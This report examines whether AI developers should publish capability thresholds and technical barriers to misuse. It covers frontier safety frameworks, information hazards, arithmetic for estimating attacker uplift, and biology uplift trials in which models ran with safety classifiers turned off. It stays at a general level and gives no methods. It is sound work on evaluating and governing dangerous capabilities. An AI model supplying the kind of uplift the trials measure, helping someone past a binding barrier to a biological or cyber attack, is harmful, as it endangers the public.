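# Publishing AI Capability Thresholds and Technical Barriers to Misuse: Effects on Forecasting and Disclosure Policy

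## Capability thresholds, technical barriers and what it means to publish them

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer promises to add stronger safeguards to a model or hold it back. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with a basic science degree serious help in making a biological weapon. A technical barrier is a lack of knowledge, skill, equipment or material that stops a person from completing a harmful project of this kind. Since 2023 several large AI companies have published their thresholds, and researchers inside and outside them study which barriers still hold. Even people who think the danger deserves watching disagree about how much of this work should be public.

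A threshold describes the model, while a barrier describes what an attacker still lacks, and the two can change separately. A model may pass every capability test its developer sets while a would-be attacker still cannot obtain the material. A barrier can also fall without any change in models, for instance because a piece of equipment becomes cheap. Knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore not enough to establish whether an attack is feasible or whether people are safe.

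Capability thresholds rest on conditional reasoning. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary customers could not easily get that help from it. Karnofsky sees one attraction of the scheme in the fact that people can commit to it without agreeing on whether the danger is close.

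*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. This is easy to measure, but it misses small models with dangerous abilities and catches large harmless ones. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but nobody yet has the data to do this well for AI. An outcome threshold is based on whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause a particular disaster. Capability thresholds are the most common choice because they are more closely related to harm than compute is, and developers can already test for them. However, they leave out much of the context in which people will use the model, including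 most of what this section calls barriers.

### Steps, barriers and uplift

Some arithmetic shows why the barriers matter so much. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the yearly harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that each success does. Where an attack needs several steps in sequence, the probability of success is a product:

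P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones.

A burglar might have an 80% chance of getting into a house unseen, a 50% chance of then finding the safe, and a 5% chance of opening it. His overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2%. A perfect floor plan, which guarantees that he finds the safe, would raise this to 4%, while having the combination instead would raise it to 40%. Opening the safe is therefore the binding barrier, the one whose removal would raise his chance of success most. Once he has the combination, finding the safe becomes the binding barrier.

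Now suppose a company sells an electronic adviser on locks and safes, and the burglar buys one. It raises his chance of opening the safe from 5% to 10%, which doubles his overall chance of success from 2% to 4%, as much as the perfect floor plan did. This gain is the device's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the system than without it. Uplift depends on who the person is and what he had before. A master locksmith would gain nothing from the device, and a burglar who already owns a good manual might gain very little. The adviser might also tempt more people to try burglary, or lead each successful burglar to a bigger haul, and Anterola and colleagues' formula treats these effects separately.

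The product rule holds only if the burglar must complete every step on the list. If he also has a 30% chance of carrying the safe away, he gets past that stage with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.7), or about 34%. Giving him the combination then multiplies his chance of getting past it by about three, rather than twenty. A claim about which barrier binds therefore depends on how completely the analyst has listed the possible routes.

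### Four things a developer can publish

"Publishing" covers several acts. The maker of the safe adviser could release any of the following, and an AI developer faces the same choice.

| Level | What the device maker could publish | The counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "If half of untrained users can open a standard home safe with our device, we will sell it only to licensed locksmiths." | The ability at which the developer will add safeguards or hold the model back |
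| Result | "Four of 40 untrained users opened the safe with the device. Two of 40 did so without it." | The outcome of a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm |
| Barrier | "Nearly everyone who failed did so at the second bolt." | The general kind of obstacle that still stops users, such as a lack of practical skill |
| Method | An account of how to get past the second bolt | Instructions that would remove the obstacle |

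The public can learn from a published capability threshold what a company is worried about and what it has promised to do, and from a test result whether to worry this year. Describing a technical barrier to misuse is most useful to safeguard developers, who learn what to strengthen, and to people seeking to misuse AI, who learn what to study. Publishing a method for overcoming the barrier mostly helps the latter, though safeguard developers would want to see it privately.

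Real disclosures sometimes refer to barriers within a threshold. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and lists the kinds of automation that would count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, contains similar cases. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction includes a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers" for state programmes, and one of Microsoft's covers a model that greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor. Neither company names the barriers in those phrases. Published results can also reveal barriers. If the device maker published its success rate for each part of the lock, readers could identify the second bolt as the barrier without being told.

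Developers have so far often published their test results as a short statement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the science, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. Such statements contain little that would help an attacker, but they are also hard for outsiders to check because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on their own private tests.

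Whether to publish even the threshold level is disputed. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, but it has kept the text confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that nobody outside the process can tell what standard the government is asking companies to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group, has written to the administration asking it to release the text.

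### Information hazards

Dual-use information is useful for both beneficial work and serious harm. For example, locksmiths need to know about safes to help people who have forgotten their combinations, and burglars can use the same knowledge to break in. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use, and so is a general-purpose AI model that is good at either subject.

The standard vocabulary for the risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and errors, which do a different kind of damage. Bostrom gives the example of a burglar, who has a better chance of robbing us if he knows where we keep our money and when we will be home.

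Four of Bostrom's types bear on thresholds and barriers.

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details. The combination of the safe is one. Bostrom's own examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, without the details. If a newspaper reports that somebody opened a supposedly unbreakable safe without a drill, a skilled thief has learned that it can be done and may work out the rest. Bostrom notes that a bare demonstration of possibility, as with the first nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed.
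- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at something that is already public. The weakness of the second bolt may have sat for years on page 212 of a trade manual, where no burglar looked. An article about it sends them to the page.
- A **template hazard** comes from offering a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom's example is a bad role model, and he has in mind implicit knowledge generally, such as the way a firm organises its work. A younger brother who tags along on a burglary picks up things that nobody ever puts into words.

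Attention hazards cause the most trouble for disclosure policy because they undermine the usual defence of publication, that the information was already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find out which would work best for him. Anyone who draws his attention to a few potent ones has done part of that search for him. So the more closely defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

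The types of hazard correspond roughly to the levels of disclosure. The method is a data hazard in nearly every case. The identity of the barrier is mainly an attention hazard, but can also be an idea hazard if nobody had thought of the weakness before. A result becomes an idea hazard when it shows that something is possible, and a full description of the test behind it could serve as a template. A bare threshold carries the least risk, but still some, because a list of thresholds shows readers which weapons AI companies fear most.

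Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards lists ways that true information can hurt people, but he doesn't say how common those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it.

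### How thresholds came to be public

In 2023, METR proposed published safety policies built on thresholds, and the first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September. Anthropic has revised it many times since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4. These documents are now called frontier safety frameworks, a frontier model being one of the most capable of its time. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Four more companies have joined since.

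When Karnofsky's primer appeared in September 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks. The number of developers with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and by December METR counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By METR's reading, nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

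In *Silent Revision*, a September study, Zhu (2026) set out to collect every public version of every framework and again found frameworks from twelve developers, although some have rewritten theirs several times. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, since California now requires large developers to publish a framework and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to keep one.

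Twelve is well short of the twenty companies that have now signed the Seoul commitments. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no published framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading companies in July, found no published framework at Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. So most of the leading American developers have published frameworks, but several makers of strong models elsewhere have not. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly in Beijing with Alibaba Cloud among the contributors, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread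 and hard to reverse. The lack of published frameworks at Chinese companies therefore does not reflect a general Chinese objection to thresholds.

None of the main sides in the debate calls for publishing methods of misuse. Advocates of publishing want to release thresholds, results and a general account of the remaining barriers so that forecasters and defenders can use them. Advocates of withholding reply that attackers can use results and barriers to decide where to focus their effort, and would share both only with people who need them for their work. Advocates of graded disclosure would give the public a summary and vetted readers more detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes this position on models that companies use internally, and proposes a combination of high-level public reports, redaction and secure audits. The three sides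 disagree about whether publication improves forecasts, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and whether a threshold keeps its meaning once the company that wrote it has a model it badly wants to release.

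## How barriers to misuse are identified and tracked

To find out which barriers still hold, an analyst divides a harmful project into stages and estimates how likely each type of attacker is to complete each one. The analyst uses these estimates, which rest on arithmetic and expert judgement, to identify the binding barrier. Researchers then have to test experimentally whether AI helps people past it, and repeat the test when better models appear. The results so far conflict. AI models beat specialists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, but they gave beginners little measurable help in a real laboratory.

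### Finding the binding barrier

Suppose a project has five stages, and analysts have estimated the following chances for two attackers working without AI. The numbers are invented.

| | Novice | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Stage 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Stage 3 | 5% | 60% |
| Stage 4 | 70% | 80% |
| Stage 5 | 60% | 20% |
| All five stages | 1.5% | 7.8% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it, so the novice's chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 1.5%. If an AI model made success at the second stage certain, his chance would rise by a factor of 1.25, to 1.9%. If it raised his chance at the third stage from 5% to 25%, his overall chance would rise by a factor of 5, to 7.6%. He would still fail the third stage three times out of four, but his overall chance would be almost as high as the specialist's.

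Help with the third stage matters most to the novice because that is the novice's weakest stage. Removing a stage divides the total chance of success by the chance of passing that stage. The novice has a 5% chance of passing the third stage, so removing it multiplies the total by 20. The same help would multiply the specialist's total by only 1.7, because her weakest stage is the fifth. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar difference between real users. AI can give non-experts information they lack the skill to use, whereas experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

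Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that the danger is smaller than it looks. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, and Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's odds would stay extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps. But low odds can still rise a lot: if AI made three of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would go from 0.8% to about 6%, an eightfold increase. Whether 6% is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do. The result is also very sensitive to the guessed probabilities. With a 70% chance at each step, the attacker would succeed 8% of the time without any AI.

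### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the pass rates for each stage gives the chance of completing a project only if each rate is measured among people who passed the earlier stages. A test that gives everyone a fresh start at each stage measures the rate among everyone instead. Suppose half of all people can do one stage and half can do another. If the two skills are unrelated, a quarter of people can do both. If the same careful people succeed at both, half can, and multiplying the two rates gives only half the true success rate.

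Attackers can also try again. A novice with a 5% chance of passing the third stage who gets ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of passing it at least once, which raises his overall chance from 1.5% to about 12%. In this example, persistence improves his chance more than the AI model did. However, retrying only helps if the earlier failures were bad luck or if he can work out what went wrong. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will fail the same way ten times. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this kind of diagnosis as an essential skill that people cannot learn from a textbook alone. A patient adviser could plausibly help with it more than a book could.

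Finally, attackers choose their route, just as a burglar who can't open a safe may carry it away. A stronger barrier at the third stage won't stop a novice who knows another way to reach the same goal. The stage model is still useful for deciding what to test first, but its output is not a forecast of how often attacks will succeed.

### What makes a good test

Once an analyst has a guess about the binding barrier, the next step is to measure whether AI lowers it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out five requirements for a hands-on test. The test must be safe, which rules out hazardous materials and also harmless ones that become hazardous if a beginner combines them wrongly. It must be "resolving", meaning that hardly anyone can finish it without AI, since otherwise AI has no room to make a difference.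 The task should represent something the attacker in question would need to do. It should be divided into segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers should be able to measure the outcomes without relying on an observer's opinion.

The requirement for segments connects a trial to the product model. Without it, participants who fail early never reach the later stages, so researchers learn nothing about how hard those stages are.

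Romero-Severson and colleagues tested their approach at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. The task was a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

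Nearly all the difficulty, and most of the difference between the groups, came on the second day. On the first day, all five people with AI succeeded, as did four of the five in the control group. On the second day, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining in the control group. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. The overall success rate was therefore 60% with AI (1 × 0.6 × 1) and 20% in the control group (0.8 × 0.25 × 1).

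A study of ten people proves very little, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say. After a second attempt, four out of five participants had succeeded with AI and three out of five without it. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates are higher than they would have been for someone working alone. By the researchers' own standard, a task that three of five beginners can finish without AI is a poor one. They recommend making such tasks harder with tight time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples.

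They go further and argue that studies of this kind should give up on statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much, and should concentrate on describing how AI helps or fails to help. In an earlier version of their study, a model that could take video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Developers and safeguard designers can learn from observations like this how the help breaks down. But a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, which description alone can't establish.

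### Written tests

Hands-on trials are slow, so most tracking relies on written tests. The best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the test. According to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, the first results came from researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university.

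About three dozen expert virologists provided the baseline by answering parts of the test in their own specialities, with access to the internet. They scored 22% on average. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. The latest models Hindustan Times reports on scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

These scores measure whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment when someone describes the problem competently. A beginner might describe it badly or not recognise a good answer. Hindustan Times also reports a study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices took the test with help from AI models. They scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half of what the latest models score by themselves. The comparison is rough, since the novices may have used weaker models,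 but it suggests that a lot of the information a model can provide never reaches the person using it.

Planning exercises come a little closer to real misuse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons programme. One group had the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to plans written with the Claude 4 models, which also contained far fewer errors that would have made them fail. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies for real misuse because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

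### The Active Site trial

The largest hands-on trial comes from Active Site, a non-profit organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks between June and August 2025. The tasks model parts of the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of the participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

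Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence about whether AI helps. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

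The partial results are more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that falls short of significance. The best guess is therefore that models from mid-2025 gave beginners a modest advantage. It is still possible that they gave none, but a threefold gain on a typical task looks unlikely.

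The researchers estimated that success in the core sequence was only 1.32 times as likely with the AI models, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Under the product model, three tasks in a row that were each 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Small advantages may fail to build up because the AI models help with some tasks and mislead people in others, but too few people have finished the sequence to tell whether this happens.

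Even a trial with harmless materials raises the question of what to disclose, because its step-by-step results show where beginners fail. Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each had a representative on the board.

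### Lack of skill or bad advice

Models that beat virologists on written tests do little for beginners in a laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by watching someone more experienced and by failing repeatedly. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. If lack of tacit knowledge is what limits beginners, better written advice will make little difference.

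Some of the trial evidence fits this view. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found something similar among trained scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

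But beginners without AI have sometimes done better than the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people and fairly basic tasks, everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

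The strongest challenge comes from a reanalysis of the same trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents work by SecureBio and RAND, an American think-tank, on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The work covers a task that begins with choosing the right components and a method for combining them. People can do this part entirely at a computer, so it requires no manual skill.

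From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. A lack of practical skill had seemed to explain the failures because, by the original count, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials. But many of those 56 had requested several components, of which only some were right.

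| | Chose correctly | Succeeded after choosing correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 56 of 60 (93%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 20% |
| Reanalysis | 29 of 60 (48%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 20% |

The total is the same in both rows, but the barriers are very different. An AI model that always chose correctly would have raised the success rate by about 7% on the original count and doubled it on the corrected count. Doubling is probably an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, and the others might have done worse than 41% even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this by saying the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%.

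They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled people in 2025, and cope better with badly written questions. If so, part of the barrier the trial measured has already gone, without anyone becoming more skilful. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, similarly told Hindustan Times that the models in the trial would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

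The dispute is therefore partly about what people measure. A control group's failures show how hard a task is without AI, but they don't separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of tacit skill. To isolate tacit skill, researchers need to know how often people fail after receiving and following correct advice. The reanalysis comes closest to measuring this, for one task, and found that tacit skill matters but was not the only obstacle.

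### What the laboratory trials leave out

The Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial both gave participants a working laboratory and the supplies they needed, so neither tested whether people could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues list this among the limits of their trial, and add that participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of a complete project. These untested stages might be the hardest for an attacker, so a 1.4-fold gain on laboratory tasks doesn't imply the same gain for the whole project.

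Material barriers have been weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic notes that synthetic DNA has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits and basic equipment is easy to get. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast biology with nuclear weapons, where governments can control the spread of fissile material. Biological materials reproduce themselves and many occur in nature, so safety depends more on the skill needed to misuse them.

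Computer attacks are easier to test from beginning to end because researchers can build a safe copy of the target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Under the product model, which multiplies the chances of passing each step, small improvements per step can abruptly change the result of such a long attack. A model with a 90% chance of passing each step would complete all 32 about 3% of the time, compared with 19% of the time at 95% per step and more than half the time at 98%.

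Researchers who counted only complete attacks might therefore see almost no successes for several generations of models and then a sudden jump. The average number of steps before the first failure rises more gradually in this example, from about 9 to 15 to 23, and gives earlier warning. But if nobody in the simulation is monitoring the network, a clumsy attack can succeed even though a company's security staff would notice it.

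### Keeping up with new models

A test is saturated when models do too well on it for it to be useful for its original purpose. The VCT is largely saturated, even though the latest models still get about 40% of it wrong. Its main use was to show that models knew less than experts, which let a developer argue that a model's advice was too poor to be dangerous. Models now score far above individual experts, so a high score could mean either that beginners are getting dangerous help or that they are getting excellent advice they can't use.

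An organiser of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that developers need regular hands-on trials for this reason. Such trials are hard to fit in before a release, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took eight weeks to run and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

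Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the VCT but less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a written test on each new model for very little money, but models now beat most such tests within months. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to interpret the quick tests that developers run in between. For instance, if a trial found little uplift from a model with a certain VCT score, a developer could be less alarmed by a similar score next time.

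It would still have to be careful, because nobody knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect. Participants in the Active Site trial had a well-equipped laboratory, no need for secrecy and models without safety classifiers, which would tend to make success more likely than in a real attempt. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong with their experiment, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Outside developers may also spend months building tools that make a released model more useful. The trial covered only novices, and METR's post describes studies of AI help for expert teams as substantially harder, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new.

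Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial with 2026 models, so the most relevant trial is more than a year old and its models are several generations behind. The comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues tests what advice the newer models give, but not what beginners would do with it.

The METR proposal allows some delay on the assumption that a company can tighten its safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. That assumption holds for models available only through the company's own service, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. If a trial six months after such a release found substantial uplift, the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

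## The case for publishing

Advocates of publishing thresholds and barriers make five arguments. Defenders and governments need time to prepare. Outsiders can only hold a company to a standard they have read. Independent scientists catch mistakes that a company misses. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Finally, an honest account of how hard a harmful project is might deter some people tempted to try it. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and they support different disclosures. For example, a company can become more accountable by publishing only its thresholds and results, but people will be deterred only if they learn about the barriers.

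### Time to prepare

Safeguards can take months or years to build, so earlier warnings are more useful. This is one reason McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for their proposed standard for reporting dangerous capability evaluations. Governments and researchers who can see test results can forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, and use the time before then to put safeguards in place and develop defences. They are also less likely to waste effort on harmless models. McCaslin and colleagues think the need is greatest for open-weight models, since a developer often cannot undo the release.

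Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants companies to disclose a new capability almost as soon as they notice it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes him and describes two cases from 2025 in which the public got no advance notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests.

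The most detailed argument for sharing this kind of information predates most of the published thresholds. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was encouraging ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, to publish more of what it learned about language models. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that most of the risk over the following few years came from the possibility of surprise. A developer that underestimates its own model will guard it poorly, and governments react mainly to what they believe AI can do. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

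Christiano considered the objection that publishing could bring dangerous AI closer, because impressive results attract investment and researchers learn from good tests what to fix. He replied that the people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also doubted that acceleration was as harmful as it sounds. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day, through better software for letting models act on their own, would slow later progress by about half a day, because somebody would have made the same easy improvements anyway. A day later on, with powerful systems to study and more people studying them, might be worth twice as much as a day now, in which case the gain would equal the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1). If later progress slowed by only a fifth of a day, the gain would be 40% of the loss (0.2 × 2 = 0.4). If it slowed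 by half a day but later days were worth four times as much, the gain would be twice the loss (0.5 × 4 = 2). Overall, he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harms, which he called a "wild guess".

Some of this is out of date. Christiano worried that too few people were investing in AI agents, and that a later burst of investment might cause a sudden jump in their abilities. Companies now spend heavily on agents, so there is less room for such a jump, and one more published result probably does little to speed up progress. His main concern is still current. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Karnofsky about Anthropic's rewritten framework, a member of METR's staff says that one of METR's principles is to prevent an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise.

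However, a warning only helps if somebody acts on it. Another participant in that discussion had hoped for rules that would slow AI down when safety required it, but says that political will has fallen well short of those hopes. Christiano also mostly left out the help that publishing could give attackers, because he was writing about AI systems seizing control rather than about people misusing them. If published results mainly inform people outside the field, in the case of misuse those people include would-be attackers. His estimate of five to ten therefore can't be applied to technical barriers without accounting for that help, which might be small for a bare test result and large for a description of what nearly worked.

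### Holding companies to their word

A company that decides what counts as dangerous only after testing its model will be tempted to decide that the model is fine. If it publishes a threshold before testing, outsiders can check its decision against that threshold. Wildeford complains that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". He would not tell them what to do, but he wants enough information to judge whether their claims are true.

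Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch, gives an example of such a comparison in the Transformer article. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could match humans across the board by 2026, but the company had no plan to have the security such a model would require in place by then. Stein-Perlman could point this out because both the prediction and the framework were public. Publication also allowed him to judge the frameworks themselves, most of which he considers "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

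Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, hoped they would also put pressure on companies from the inside. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that a company should work hard to have safeguards ready once it has said a model isn't safe without them, since falling short in public would be embarrassing. He thought this could work even if the commitments were not ironclad.

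But embarrassment also gives a company a reason to avoid finding out whether its model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it argued that the old version had created this incentive. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research group GovAI, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. The stricter a threshold's requirements, the stronger this motive becomes, and it is strongest where the company both designs the test and interprets the result.

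A company can also change the threshold. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as a way to keep what had worked while making its decisions more transparent. Critics could compare the two policies line by line because Anthropic had published both, but they couldn't make the company keep the old one. Publication therefore lets outsiders see when a company breaks a commitment, but a regulator, customer or employee has to care enough to penalise the company for it.

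### Catching mistakes

Even an honest company makes errors that outsiders could find. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers present their safety results in documents that look like scientific papers but often leave out basic facts about the method. For its tests of o3, for example, OpenAI took a published set of multiple-choice biology questions and made them open-ended. This probably improved the test, but a reader who doesn't know exactly what changed can't compare the score with anyone else's. Another reviewer, quoted by Transformer, looked at the biological tests for OpenAI's o1-preview, couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

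McCaslin and colleagues want AI testing to follow clinical medicine, where a common reporting standard specifies what a write-up must contain. They also list industries that misled the public about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars. Fuller publication would have let other scientists see the problem with Vioxx, but it would have achieved little in Volkswagen's case because the tests themselves were rigged. Outsiders needed to test the cars, as they sometimes need to test AI models.

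The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows how much rechecking a result can matter, since it found that bad advice, and not only poor manual skill, had held participants back. But it relied on laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, which contain far more detail than a summary of results. The main difficulty with the argument from error correction is that the details a scientist would need to check a finding about a barrier are often the ones that would help an attacker get past it. A few well-chosen reviewers may also catch most of the errors that public release would expose. McCaslin and colleagues partly concede the point, since they would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body that publishes a statement about them.

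### Agreeing on conditions

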